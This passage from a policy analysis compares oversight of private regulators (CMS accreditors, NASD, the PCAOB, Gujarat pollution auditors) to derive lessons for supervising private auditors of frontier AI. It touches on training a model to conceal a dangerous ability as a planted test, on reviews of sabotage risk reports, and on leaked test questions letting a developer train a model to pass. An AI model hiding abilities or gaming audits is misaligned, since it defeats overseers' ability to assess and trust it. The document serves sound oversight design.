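CMS had tried this on 30 inspections between June 2018 and August 2019, 11 of them at general hospitals. The observers saw things that comparing results could not have revealed. Some accreditors kept to a strict timetable for each part of the inspection, even when they found something that needed a closer look. Some treated parts of the inspection as yes-or-no questions, which can miss subtle hospital-wide problems. Some may have accepted a hospital's word that it complied, without checking documents or watching the staff at work.

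The new method introduces a "process disparity rate," the share of required checks that observers did not see the accreditor's team perform. If the team should have examined 100 Medicare requirements and the observers saw it examine 75, the rate is 25 percent. The rate does not measure whether inspectors noticed the problems that were there, so a team that examined all 100 requirements carelessly would still have a rate of zero. State inspectors will still investigate complaints at accredited hospitals, which gives CMS some results to compare, but complaints are not a representative sample.

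Accreditors may also behave differently when CMS is watching. During the trials, CMS told them in advance which inspections it would observe, and it worried that they would send their best teams. CMS reports that they did not, because the same inspectors seldom turned up twice. That is decent evidence against hand-picked teams, but ordinary inspectors may still be more careful than usual with a government observer in the room. The final rule requires observers to come unannounced. CMS has warned that it may not always enforce this, because accreditors often change their schedules a day or two ahead and observers then have to rebook their flights.

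An accreditor that scores badly will have to give CMS a plan of correction within ten business days, and CMS will publish the plan after approving it. CMS dropped another proposal, which would have helped with file review by having accreditors send it all their inspection reports. It will continue to get most of them only when it asks.

Giving up repeat inspections seems like a mistake, because they show how much inspectors miss, while observation shows why. CMS could have kept a small number of repeat inspections, done them within days rather than weeks, and also published the findings that favored the accreditor.

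### How the SEC investigated NASD

File review and repeat inspection both look for failures by individual inspectors. The odd-eighths affair was a failure of the whole organization, and the SEC uncovered its extent only through a full investigation.

The case began with two outside economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, who had no access to NASD's files. They examined dealers' published quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks in 1991 and found that dealers almost never used odd eighths of a dollar in 70 of them. Traders used the full range of eighths for similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges. Christie and Schultz could not find an innocent explanation and raised the possibility that the dealers were colluding. Newspapers reported the study in late May 1994. Almost immediately, dealers in Microsoft, Amgen and Cisco started quoting odd eighths, and the gap between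 buying and selling prices in those stocks fell sharply.

The SEC opened an investigation that autumn. It could demand documents and testimony under oath, and it obtained recordings of traders' telephone calls in which dealers pressured others who had narrowed their prices. Its report, published in August 1996, found that NASD had seen signs of the practice and had not looked into them properly. NASD had also been lax with dealers who reported trades late or refused to honor the prices they had quoted.

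NASD did, however, energetically pursue small firms that used Nasdaq's automatic trading system to profit at the dealers' expense, a practice the dealers wanted to stop. An inspector who read only NASD's disciplinary files from those years might have concluded that it was a vigorous regulator. To see the bias, the inspector would have had to compare the cases NASD brought with the ones it didn't.

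The SEC censured NASD, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. NASD promised to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance, examinations and enforcement, and to protect the independence of its regulatory staff. It had already moved regulation into a subsidiary separate from the Nasdaq market at the start of 1996, on the advice of a panel it had appointed, led by former senator Warren Rudman. It later sold Nasdaq.

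An investigation like this can uncover what routine inspection cannot, including private conversations and the motives behind a pattern of enforcement. But this one came late. Investors had been overpaying for years before the economists noticed, and the SEC then took about two years to report. With other kinds of failure, such a delay can be deadly, as it was with the Boeing 737 MAX, where the main inquiries followed the crashes.

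The affair also came to light only because the quotes were public. Faulty audits of released AI models can be exposed in a similar way, since anyone can test the models and compare the results with what the auditor said. Outsiders cannot make this comparison when a developer uses a model only internally, or when the audit's evidence stays secret.

### Why sampling fails with twelve audits

In 2019, CMS re-inspected 99 of more than 3,300 accredited hospitals, or 3 percent, which was too few to learn much about most of the accreditors. The Joint Commission had accredited 88 of the 99, DNV seven, and the other two accreditors three and one. CMS publishes no rate based on fewer than five inspections, so two of the four hospital accreditors had none. DNV's rate rose from 43 percent to 67 percent the next year, but those rates were based on seven and nine inspections, so the change could easily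 be chance.

A private regulator of frontier AI would give the government far fewer audits to sample. Suppose it audits six developers twice a year, for 12 audits in total, and each audit has a 10 percent chance of having missed a serious failure. The government rechecks three of the audits, and its inspectors catch every failure the auditors missed. The chance that all three rechecks find nothing is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent. Even if the government rechecks all 12 audits, the chance of finding nothing is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or 28 percent.

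A year of clean rechecks is therefore weak evidence that the private regulator is doing well. A regulator that missed a serious failure in 22 percent of its audits would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 12 rechecks in a row. If it missed one in 10 percent of its audits, the government would need 29 rechecks to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one miss. That would take about two and a half years if the government rechecked every audit, and almost ten years if it rechecked three a year, by which time developers would have replaced their models many times.

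Real rechecks would do worse than this. If the government's inspectors caught only half of what the auditors had missed, 12 rechecks would find nothing 54 percent of the time. The audits are also unlikely to be independent, because an auditor who overlooks a problem at a developer in the spring will often overlook it again in the autumn. If the two audits of each developer always succeeded or failed together, rechecking all 12 would reveal no more than rechecking one for each of the six developers, and even perfect rechecks would find nothing 53 percent of the time.

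Competition among private regulators makes it even harder to judge them by rechecking their audits. Suppose four regulators each did three audits a year, and the government rechecked every audit without error. A regulator that missed serious failures in 30 percent of its audits would still pass all three rechecks about a third of the time, while one that missed them in 10 percent would fail at least one recheck 27 percent of the time. With only one year of results, the government could easily punish the wrong regulator.

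So a parent agency for AI should recheck every audit, at least in the early years, rather than sample a few percent as Medicare does. Twelve rechecks is far fewer than the 315 that CMS managed in 2019, although each would need people with much scarcer skills. This is close to the duplication of work that Thomas objects to, but it may be acceptable for so few audits. If the agency cannot recheck every audit, it should choose those where a miss would matter most, such as audits of a model much more capable than the one before it, rather than a representative sample. It should also treat each miss as an incident to explain, as accident investigators do, because a percentage based on 12 cases means very little.

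The agency can learn more from the same 12 audits by checking how individual tests were graded. Each audit consists of hundreds or thousands of tests, and someone has to judge each result. Inspectors could regrade a few hundred of these results and estimate the error rate fairly precisely. This would catch careless grading but not a danger that the auditors never thought to test for, which may well be the more serious failure.

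Regulators can also get around the small numbers by planting failures. Clinical laboratories in the United States have to analyze specimens whose contents the sender knows, so that regulators can see how often they get the answer wrong. In the same way, an AI agency could train a model to conceal a dangerous ability, give it to the private auditors and see whether they found the ability. It could do this as often as it liked, without waiting for a real failure. A good score would not prove much, because planted flaws might be easier to find than natural ones and auditors might try harder if they recognized the test. For the same reasons, a bad score would be strong evidence that the auditors miss real flaws too.

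### What an inspector of AI audits needs to see

An important advantage of repeat inspection for AI models is that a developer can keep an exact copy of the model it gave the auditors, while nobody can preserve a hospital as it was on the day of the accreditor's visit. If the government's inspectors test that copy with the same settings, the objection that the two inspections took place on different days mostly disappears. Some variation would remain, because models do not always give the same answer twice and some testers are better than others. The objection also still applies to whatever surrounds the model, such as the staff who monitor its use or the security of the building. The agency would have to require developers to keep the copies for a set period.

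Inspectors would need the same kind of access to the model that the auditors had, and sometimes more. A developer usually places safeguards around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. To learn what the model could do if someone got past these safeguards, testers need a version without them. If the auditors had only the public version, the inspectors should report that.

Inspectors would also need the complete test records. From a summary reporting that a model failed to help with a biological weapon in 200 attempts, they can't tell what the testers asked, how long they kept trying, what tools they gave the model or whether they left other tests out of the report. The records should include abandoned tests and earlier drafts of the audit report, because it would be an important clue if the findings were softened after the developer read a draft. After the Kansas City case,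 it would be sensible for the auditor's systems to send these records to the agency automatically as the tests run, so that nobody can alter them before an inspection.

The developer's internal evidence may be the hardest thing to get. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, and reviews of the company's risk reports. METR is not a delegated regulator and has no parent agency, so its access depends on what Anthropic agrees to share.

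METR's access has varied between reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions. METR (2026) also received an unredacted version of the sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and reviewed the redactions made for the public. A reviewer who has read both versions can tell outsiders whether the redactions leave a misleading impression, even though outsiders can't see the evidence themselves.

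The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no marked redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used its models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen only some of this evidence and did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. It is harder for a reviewer to request evidence that a developer has not fully described than to request a passage marked as redacted.

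METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR could see enough of the survey to judge that its results were weak evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed. Making that criticism requires knowing how many people answered and exactly what they were asked. An inspector who receives only the developer's summary of a survey, or the auditor's summary of that summary, will miss such problems.

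The agency therefore needs a legal right to everything the private auditor saw, and to evidence the auditor should have requested but didn't. The agency need not publish this evidence. Federal law bars CMS from disclosing most accreditors' inspection reports, yet CMS can demand any of them. Under a similar rule, an AI agency's own staff could read the unredacted evidence on secure premises. The agency should also decide what the public version leaves out, because the developer and its paid auditor have little reason to include the kind of detail that allowed two economists to catch out NASD.

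## Choosing and removing board members

The SEC appoints all five members of the PCAOB's board and can remove them at will. It appoints none of FINRA's governors, but it must approve any change to the bylaws that divide the seats between the industry and the public. NERC's bylaws, which FERC approves, reserve every seat except the president's for independent trustees. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Board lets each legal regulator appoint its own board but requires a non-lawyer chair and a non-lawyer majority.

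| | PCAOB | FINRA | NERC | Legal regulators, England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes candidates | Anyone can apply to the SEC | A nominating committee; firms can add names by petition | A nominating committee | Each regulator |
| Who chooses | The SEC | Member firms elect seven governors; the board appoints most of the others | A committee of members' representatives | Each regulator |
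| Can the parent agency veto a candidate? | It makes the choice itself | No | No | No |
| Can the parent agency remove a member? | Yes, at will | Only for serious misconduct or failure to enforce the rules, after a hearing | It has no express power to | No |
| Term | Five years, at most twice | Three years, at most twice in a row | Three years, renewable | Varies |

### Who counts as independent

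Congress wanted the PCAOB's board to understand auditing but be independent of auditors. The statute, which PolicyRisk's *§7211 Establishment; Administrative Provisions* reproduces, requires exactly two of the five members to be current or former certified public accountants. An accountant who chairs the board must have been out of practice for at least five years. All five members work full time, and none may take money from an accounting firm apart from fixed retirement payments. The SEC must consult the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary about appointments, but neither can veto them, and the Senate doesn't vote on them.

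FINRA has a much looser test for the public governors who make up a majority of its board. They need only have stayed out of the brokerage business for the past year and have no material business relationship with a brokerage, so an executive who retired from one 13 months ago could qualify.

NERC's independent trustees may not work for NERC or its members, or have ties that would interfere with their judgment. But the committee that elects them consists largely of power companies' representatives, so a trustee who wants another term needs the industry's votes. Congress intended something like this when it required NERC to be independent of the companies it regulates and also to give them fair representation in choosing its directors.

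The Legal Services Board has the strictest definition of a "lay" member, which is someone who has never been authorized to practice law anywhere in the United Kingdom. Even a person who spent one year as a solicitor in the 1980s is excluded. This works because many people who have never practiced law can judge whether a legal regulator is treating the public fairly. The definition does not exclude a consultant whose main clients are law firms, so the regulators need separate rules for such conflicts.

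### The SEC replaces the PCAOB's board twice

One PCAOB member's term ends each year, on October 24. If the SEC under a new administration waited for terms to expire, it would need almost three years to appoint three of the five members. The SEC did not wait for terms to expire in 2021 or 2025.

On June 4, 2021, the SEC removed the PCAOB's chair, William Duhnke, who had more than a year left in his term. It also invited candidates for all five board seats (Ho 2021, *SEC Removes PCAOB Chairman Duhnke, Seeks to Fill All Board Member Positions*). Gary Gensler had become SEC chair under President Biden less than seven weeks earlier. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders and several left-leaning groups had been pressing him for weeks, according to a Politico article quoted in *PCAOB: SEC Fires Chair Duhnke & Looks to Install a New Board* (2021).

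Two Republican commissioners objected in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce and Commissioner Roisman on The Commission's Actions* (2021). They accepted that the SEC could dismiss members without cause, a power it has had since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. But they called the SEC's action "unmoored from any practical standard" and warned against replacing the board with every change of administration. The SEC had also looked for a new board in 2017, but by then one seat was vacant, two terms had expired and a third was about to expire, according to Clayton's *James R. Doty, Chairman of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, Agrees* (2017).

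The next administration did what Peirce and Roisman had warned against. The SEC had appointed Erica Williams to succeed Duhnke, and her term ran to October 2029. She resigned in July 2025 at the request of Paul Atkins, President Trump's SEC chair, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members* (2026). On July 23, the day after she left, Atkins invited candidates for the whole board in *Statement on Commencement of Appointment Process for Five Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Seats* (2025).

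On January 30, 2026, the SEC named four new members to the PCAOB. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had retired from the audit firm Ernst & Young (EY) in 2019 after 40 years. Two sitting members left before their terms ended, and only George Botic stayed on (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). When Logothetis took office that February, he thanked Peirce, who was still an SEC commissioner, by name.

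### What changed under the new boards

Enforcement rose steeply after the first replacement and fell after Williams left. Williams had taken office in January 2022. The figures below, from Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, cover cases about how audits were performed.

| Year | Cases | US respondents | Non-US respondents | Penalties ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 1.5 |
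| 2021 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 1.1 |
| 2022 | 29 | 14 | 15 | 10.5 |
| 2023 | 37 | 19 | 18 | 19.7 |
| 2024 | 40 | 23 | 17 | 35.5 |
| 2025 | 33 | 16 | 17 | 17.6 |

The PCAOB imposed 76 percent of the audit penalties in its history during Williams's three and a half years. The new board probably deserves much, but not all, of the credit. In 2022, the PCAOB gained the ability to inspect and investigate firms based in China, which any board would presumably have used. Most of that year's extra cases were against foreign respondents, while cases against American ones rose only from 12 to 14. A single $25 million fine made up 70 percent of the 2024 total.

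The fall in enforcement in 2025 also needs careful interpretation. The PCAOB finished five audit cases that year after Williams left, with about $300,000 in penalties, compared with 28 cases and $17.3 million earlier in the year. The consultancy Brattle, using its own count, also found that 98 percent of the year's PCAOB penalties came before Williams resigned. But the second half of 2024 had been slow too, with ten cases against nine in the second half of 2025. Four of those nine came in the three weeks before Williams left, perhaps because a departing chair wanted to finish them. The PCAOB had an acting chair for the rest of 2025, so these figures reflect the removal of the old leadership more than the choices of the new one.

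The inspection results of the four largest audit firms have improved surprisingly fast. The usual measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. For the four firms together, it was 26 percent in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37 percent to 28 percent and then to 5 percent. George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, reports these figures in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) and estimates the odds of so large an overall drop in 2025 happening by chance at 1 in 14,000.

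Even with chance ruled out, the cause is unclear. The firms may have kept improving, and the PCAOB's own October 2026 report found that audit quality did, according to Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. The PCAOB may also have picked easier audits to inspect. Kramer suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed some of the inspectors' proposed findings. Audit firms have 30 days to contest a draft report with the board, which can change it, and they can then ask the SEC for a review. All four reports carried the same date the previous year, but this time EY's came two months after the first two. Kramer admits that this explanation is speculation about a process the law keeps secret.

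The suspicion is hard to dispel because Logothetis, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all came from EY. Neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has disclosed whether the three stepped aside from EY's report. The PCAOB's *Ethics Code* (2003) bars members from decisions about a former employer for their first 12 months, but only if they left that employer within the five years before their appointment. Logothetis left in 2019, so this bar doesn't apply to him, which leaves only a vaguer rule against creating the appearance of bias.

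The clearest change is in the rules. In 2024, under Williams, the PCAOB adopted a standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work. It would have required firms that audit more than 100 companies to appoint at least one outsider to evaluate their judgments about their own quality control systems. Lynn (2026), in *PCAOB to Consider Amendments to Quality Control Standard*, cites a Reuters report that Atkins pushed to delay the standard after hearing from audit firms. In September 2026 the new board voted to drop the outside reviewer requirement, subject to the SEC's approval.

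Logothetis argued that the reviewer would be a weak safeguard, since the audit firm would choose, pay and evaluate the reviewer and could also remove them. Ho, in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, also reports that the PCAOB's investor advisers had asked it to keep the reviewer requirement, and that Botic voted for the whole package but was disappointed the board did not keep the requirement for the five largest firms. Logothetis's reasoning is sound, but it also applies to his own board, because the SEC chooses the PCAOB's members, approves the budget that pays them and can dismiss them at any time.

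The new board has been open about following the SEC's lead. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis said the PCAOB's work was grounded in a framework that Atkins had laid out. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August 2026 the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

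### Capture or politics

Appointing new members is the fastest way to fix a board that has grown too close to its industry. When NASD favored the dealers it regulated, the SEC could not install new governors, so it spent about two years investigating and then negotiated reforms. The SEC does appoint the PCAOB's board, and in 2021 it opened every seat to new candidates in one afternoon.

The same speed lets each administration reshape the private body to suit its own views. The PCAOB became much stricter under one president's appointees and loosened its rules under the next president's. Supporters could say that the 2021 change corrected leniency and the 2025 change corrected overreach, and the SEC never had to show that either claim was true. The power therefore protects the public task only as long as the parent agency is committed to that task. How directly the president controls the agency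 also matters. That depends on whether he can dismiss commissioners at will, which is the issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

FINRA's arrangement avoids these swings, but a public majority can still weaken as its members' interests change, and the SEC has no quick way to replace them. Staggered terms that the agency had to respect would fall between FINRA's arrangement and the PCAOB's. They would have delayed both overhauls of the PCAOB by years, even if one of them was needed. A smaller step would let the agency end a term early only after publishing its reasons and giving the member a chance to answer. This would not stop a determined agency, but it would supply the standard that Peirce and Roisman found missing.

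### Inspectors who leaked to KPMG

Rules about who sits on a regulator's board do little to control its staff. Between 2015 and 2017, PCAOB inspectors passed secret inspection plans to KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, even though the SEC had chosen the entire board and most of its members were not accountants.

KPMG had been doing badly in inspections and wanted better results, so it hired a PCAOB employee, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential material with him and told his new supervisors about it. Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector, kept giving Sweet more until she joined KPMG as well. A third PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, then leaked plans to Holder while looking for a job at KPMG, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*. The SEC's order records that the leaks showed which audits the PCAOB would inspect, how it selected them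 and what its inspectors would focus on. KPMG staff used the leaked lists to go back over the files of audits they had already signed off.

KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over the leak and over cheating on internal training exams. By October of that year, judges had sentenced Holder, Wada and KPMG's former head of audit quality, David Middendorf, to prison terms ranging from eight months to a year and a day, according to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019). According to the law firm King & Spalding, an appeals court later held in another case that a regulator's confidential plans were not "property" under the fraud laws, and prosecutors conceded that their evidence against Middendorf and Wada therefore fell short. A judge threw out those two convictions in February 2024, according to Law360's *USA v. Middendorf et al*. Bloomberg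 Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that the other convictions have also been thrown out.

A private AI regulator would hold secrets at least as tempting, such as the questions in an unannounced safety test, which a developer could use to train its model to pass. Legislators should make leaking such material a separate crime, so that prosecutors do not have to prove that the material is property.

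Before the leak, the PCAOB's *Ethics Code* required staff who negotiated for a job with an audit firm to disclose this and withdraw from matters directly affecting that firm. After leaving, they could not represent anyone before the PCAOB for a year, but they could start work at the firm immediately. After the leak, the PCAOB barred senior staff for a year from seeking jobs at the firms they inspect, according to MLex's *PCAOB imposes one-year revolving door ban after alleged KPMG leak*.

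That ban would probably have made Sweet less useful, because a list of this year's inspections has little value next year, though knowledge of how the PCAOB selects audits stays relevant longer. It might have done less to stop Wada, who leaked while still at the PCAOB, because an inspector who hopes for a job at an audit firm can still do it favors and wait a year. Restricting and logging access to the inspection plans would address such leaks more directly.

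### AI experts with shares in the developers

A private AI regulator would have a harder time finding board members without conflicts of interest. With so few frontier developers, many of the people who best understand their models work for one, used to, or hope to. Many also hold shares or options in their employers, which might rise sharply in value if a regulator approved a model. A retired audit partner's fixed pension, by contrast, does not grow with the firm's profits.

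Owning shares can also bias a regulator toward harshness. Suppose a board member who used to work at one developer and still owns its stock votes on whether a rival may release a model. Delaying the rival could make the member richer. A rule barring members from cases about their former employers would not cover this vote.

Requiring people to sell their shares (divestment) removes that incentive, and the PCAOB already bans its members and staff from having any financial interest in an audit firm. Divestment could be expensive for AI experts, because shares in a company that isn't publicly traded may be hard to sell and a large gain brings a large tax bill. Federal officials who must sell assets to take office can defer that tax, but employees of a private regulator couldn't unless Congress changed the tax code. The cost would be greatest for people who joined a developer early, who may also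 be some of the most knowledgeable.

Recusal burdens people less but covers fewer decisions. It works for an individual case, such as a fine or a contested audit, but badly for rules, because a rule on, for example, how to test for biological weapons affects every developer. The PCAOB's code does not count a decision as indirectly affecting a former employer if the decision affects similar firms to the same degree. Recusal can also leave few people to decide a case. If three members of a five-member board had worked for the same developer, the other two would decide all of its cases.

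Cooling-off periods can apply before or after someone works for the regulator. A long period beforehand weakens loyalty to old colleagues, but AI changes quickly, and a researcher two years away from a developer might know little about how it now trains its models. A period afterward protects against favors to a future employer, but there are so few possible employers that it could rule out most of a tester's job options. The regulator could pay people during that time, which is expensive but probably better than losing good candidates.

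These objections apply much more strongly to the staff than to the board. Testers need current technical skills, so the regulator may have to hire people who recently worked for developers, then make them sell their shares and keep them off audits of their old employer. Board members mainly need to question what the testers tell them. The regulator could therefore apply something close to the English rule to most seats and fill them with people who have never worked for a frontier developer, such as specialists in aviation safety, biosecurity or consumer protection. Academic AI researchers could fill others, though a professor whose laboratory runs on a developer's grants or free computing would not be meaningfully independent.

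Pay will affect who applies. In 2026 the SEC cut the PCAOB chair's salary by 52 percent and the other members' salaries by 42 percent, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *A New Day at the PCAOB*. An AI regulator that paid its board poorly would attract more people who could live on private wealth, which in this field is often stock in an AI developer.

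## Controlling budgets, fees and who pays the examiner

The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget every year, which gives it regular influence over the PCAOB and meant it could push down salaries there. In individual examinations, the firm being examined often pays the examiner who visits its factory or tests its AI model.

Who pays the examiner, who sets the amount and whether payment depends on the findings are separate questions. An industry can pay for all of its own regulation without much harm if the law fixes each firm's share and no firm can withhold it. Payment by the firm becomes dangerous when the firm also picks its examiner, negotiates the fee and can hire someone else after a bad report. Credit rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated, are the best-known case.

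### Yearly budgets and levies

Listed companies and brokerages pay the PCAOB's levy, not the audit firms it regulates, so an audit firm that resents an inspection has no payment to withhold. *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025) reports that the levy for 2026 is $306 million, of which companies pay $280.3 million and brokerages $25.7 million.

The SEC approves both the levy and the budget. Its *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes the ten-month cycle for the 2026 budget. In March 2025, the PCAOB described its plans and the SEC replied with general guidance. The PCAOB then sent a preliminary budget, which SEC staff discussed with it over several meetings. On November 26, the SEC issued a "passback" letter, which was late because of the government shutdown. The board adopted its budget on December 19, and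 the SEC approved it on January 22, 2026. The SEC therefore had three chances to shape the figures before its final vote. During the year, the PCAOB cannot spend outside the approved budget without requesting a supplement, and it must report to the SEC every quarter.

The White House budget office also applies automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, even though the money comes from a levy. The cuts mostly delay spending by a year. For 2026 the PCAOB had to hold back 5.7 percent of its budget, or $20.6 million, but it could use the $22.8 million it had held back in 2025.

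Each year, FERC similarly approves NERC's budget and the charge that funds it. The charge depends on electricity use, so a power company cannot lower its share by arguing with NERC.

FINRA sets its own budget. The SEC can suspend a fee change if FINRA tries to charge too much, but the SEC has no comparable way to stop FINRA from spending too little. If FINRA cut its enforcement staff and kept its fees the same, it would have no fee change to file, and the SEC would have to discover the cut by inspecting FINRA.

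### Did the SEC starve the PCAOB?

An agency that approves a regulator's budget can use that power to cut waste or to leave the regulator unable to do its job. The PCAOB's recent budgets show how hard it can be to tell which the agency is doing.

| Year | PCAOB budget ($ million) | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 399.7 | +3.9% |
| 2026 | 362.1 | −9.4% |
| 2027 (awaiting SEC approval in late November) | 350 | −3.3% |

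The SEC's influence is clearest in the pay of PCAOB board members. Paul Atkins had objected to it for years. In 2007, as a commissioner, he voted against the PCAOB's next budget over a raise of about 3 percent. In July 2025, as chair, he said he expected the SEC to consider board pay when it reviewed the 2026 budget. CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) reports that the board offered a 20 percent cut that October. After the passback letter, it adopted much deeper cuts.

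The chair's salary fell from $672,676 to about $323,000, and each of the other four members' salaries fell from $546,891 to about $317,000. These cuts accounted for only about $1.3 million of the $37.6 million budget reduction, but they made clear to the board that the SEC had the final say. Atkins also openly wanted more than savings. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (Atkins, 2026), he called the budget "an initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission."

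The 2026 budget probably left the PCAOB with enough money to do its work. Its acting chair, George Botic, pointed out in *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget* that spending in 2025 was running about 6 percent under budget, so the new budget was only 3.7 percent below current spending. He expected staff to fall from 864 to 817 and promised that the PCAOB would still carry out every inspection the law requires. Botic had reasons to sound confident, since he was defending a budget the SEC wanted while the SEC was choosing the next board. But the departing board member Christina Ho (not the journalist cited above) thought the cut was too small. She noted that the budget had grown by about 40 percent between 2022 and 2025, and that since 2018 the PCAOB had underspent its budget by an average of more than 7 percent a year. By her figures, even a budget of $350 million would be about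 a fifth larger than the 2022 budget, before adjusting for inflation.

Any harm from the cuts may take years to show. King & Spalding reports that one board member worried about keeping talented staff and attracting good leaders. Another member, Kara Stein, pointed out that the law lets the PCAOB match private-sector pay, which she considered essential to regulating such a complex profession.

The total also doesn't show what the money is for. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that, under the strategic plan approved with the budget, the PCAOB will concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. A firm can have poor quality controls before any investor loses money. According to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*, 59 percent of the 2025 audit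 cases against foreign respondents, and 6 percent of those against American ones, alleged only quality control violations. These made up about a third of the year's audit cases. The PCAOB could drop most such cases without cutting its budget.

In its order, the SEC checks that the PCAOB can properly recover its planned spending through the levy and that the levy does not exceed that spending. Both tests set a ceiling, but neither ensures that the budget is large enough. Congress could add a floor, for example by requiring the budget to cover a stated number of inspections. The agency would also need staff who can judge whether a budget is adequate. By late 2025, the SEC had lost 15 percent of its staff in a year, and Ho reports losses of around 40 percent in some divisions, including the Office of the Chief Accountant, which helps review the PCAOB's budget.

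### The Gujarat experiment

A levy protects the PCAOB from the audit firms, but those firms still depend on clients who choose and pay them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tested what happens when clients lose that choice. The researchers ran it with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

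Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to submit a yearly audit. In the group studied, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited in three seasons to measure air and water pollution. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

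The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Each plant under the new rules got a randomly assigned auditor, whom it could not replace. A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. These "back-checks" resembled the repeat inspections that Medicare is giving up. In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to their accuracy. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

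Under the old rules, the audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59 percent were above it. Auditors also often reported readings just under the limit, which made a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean. The table compares the two groups near the end of the second year.

| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
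|---|---|---|
| Share of readings within the limit, all pollutants: auditors' figure minus back-check figure | 29 points | 5 points |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new rules removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Some auditing firms worked in both groups at once, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

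About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at comparison plants, with most of the drop in water pollution. This result is less secure than the one on reporting because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings roughly halves the estimated drop. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had records of violations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

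The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains why pollution fell while compliance hardly changed. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where they found more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore gave the dirtiest plants a much stronger reason to clean up than they gave the rest.

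### Which part of the package worked?

Each plant got either all of the new rules or none, so the experiment measured only their combined effect. It cannot show whether random assignment would have worked without back-checks, or whether back-checks would have worked if plants had kept choosing their auditors.

Auditors under the new rules reported higher pollution from the start, a year before accuracy pay began, so assignment, central payment and back-checks together must have had some effect. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at those plants rose by another 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that accuracy pay helped too, but everyone under the new rules became eligible for it at the same time, so the estimate depends on nothing else having changed for them at the start of that year.

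Higher pay alone seems an unlikely explanation. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the old average, but taking proper measurements cost an estimated 26,000 more than taking none. An auditor who cared only about money would have accepted the raise and kept inventing readings, unless back-checks made that risky. Duflo and colleagues make a similar argument about the other parts of the reform. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win business, even when a fifth of the readings are back-checked.

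The reform seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300 from cleaner air and water. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

### Why paying for violations can backfire

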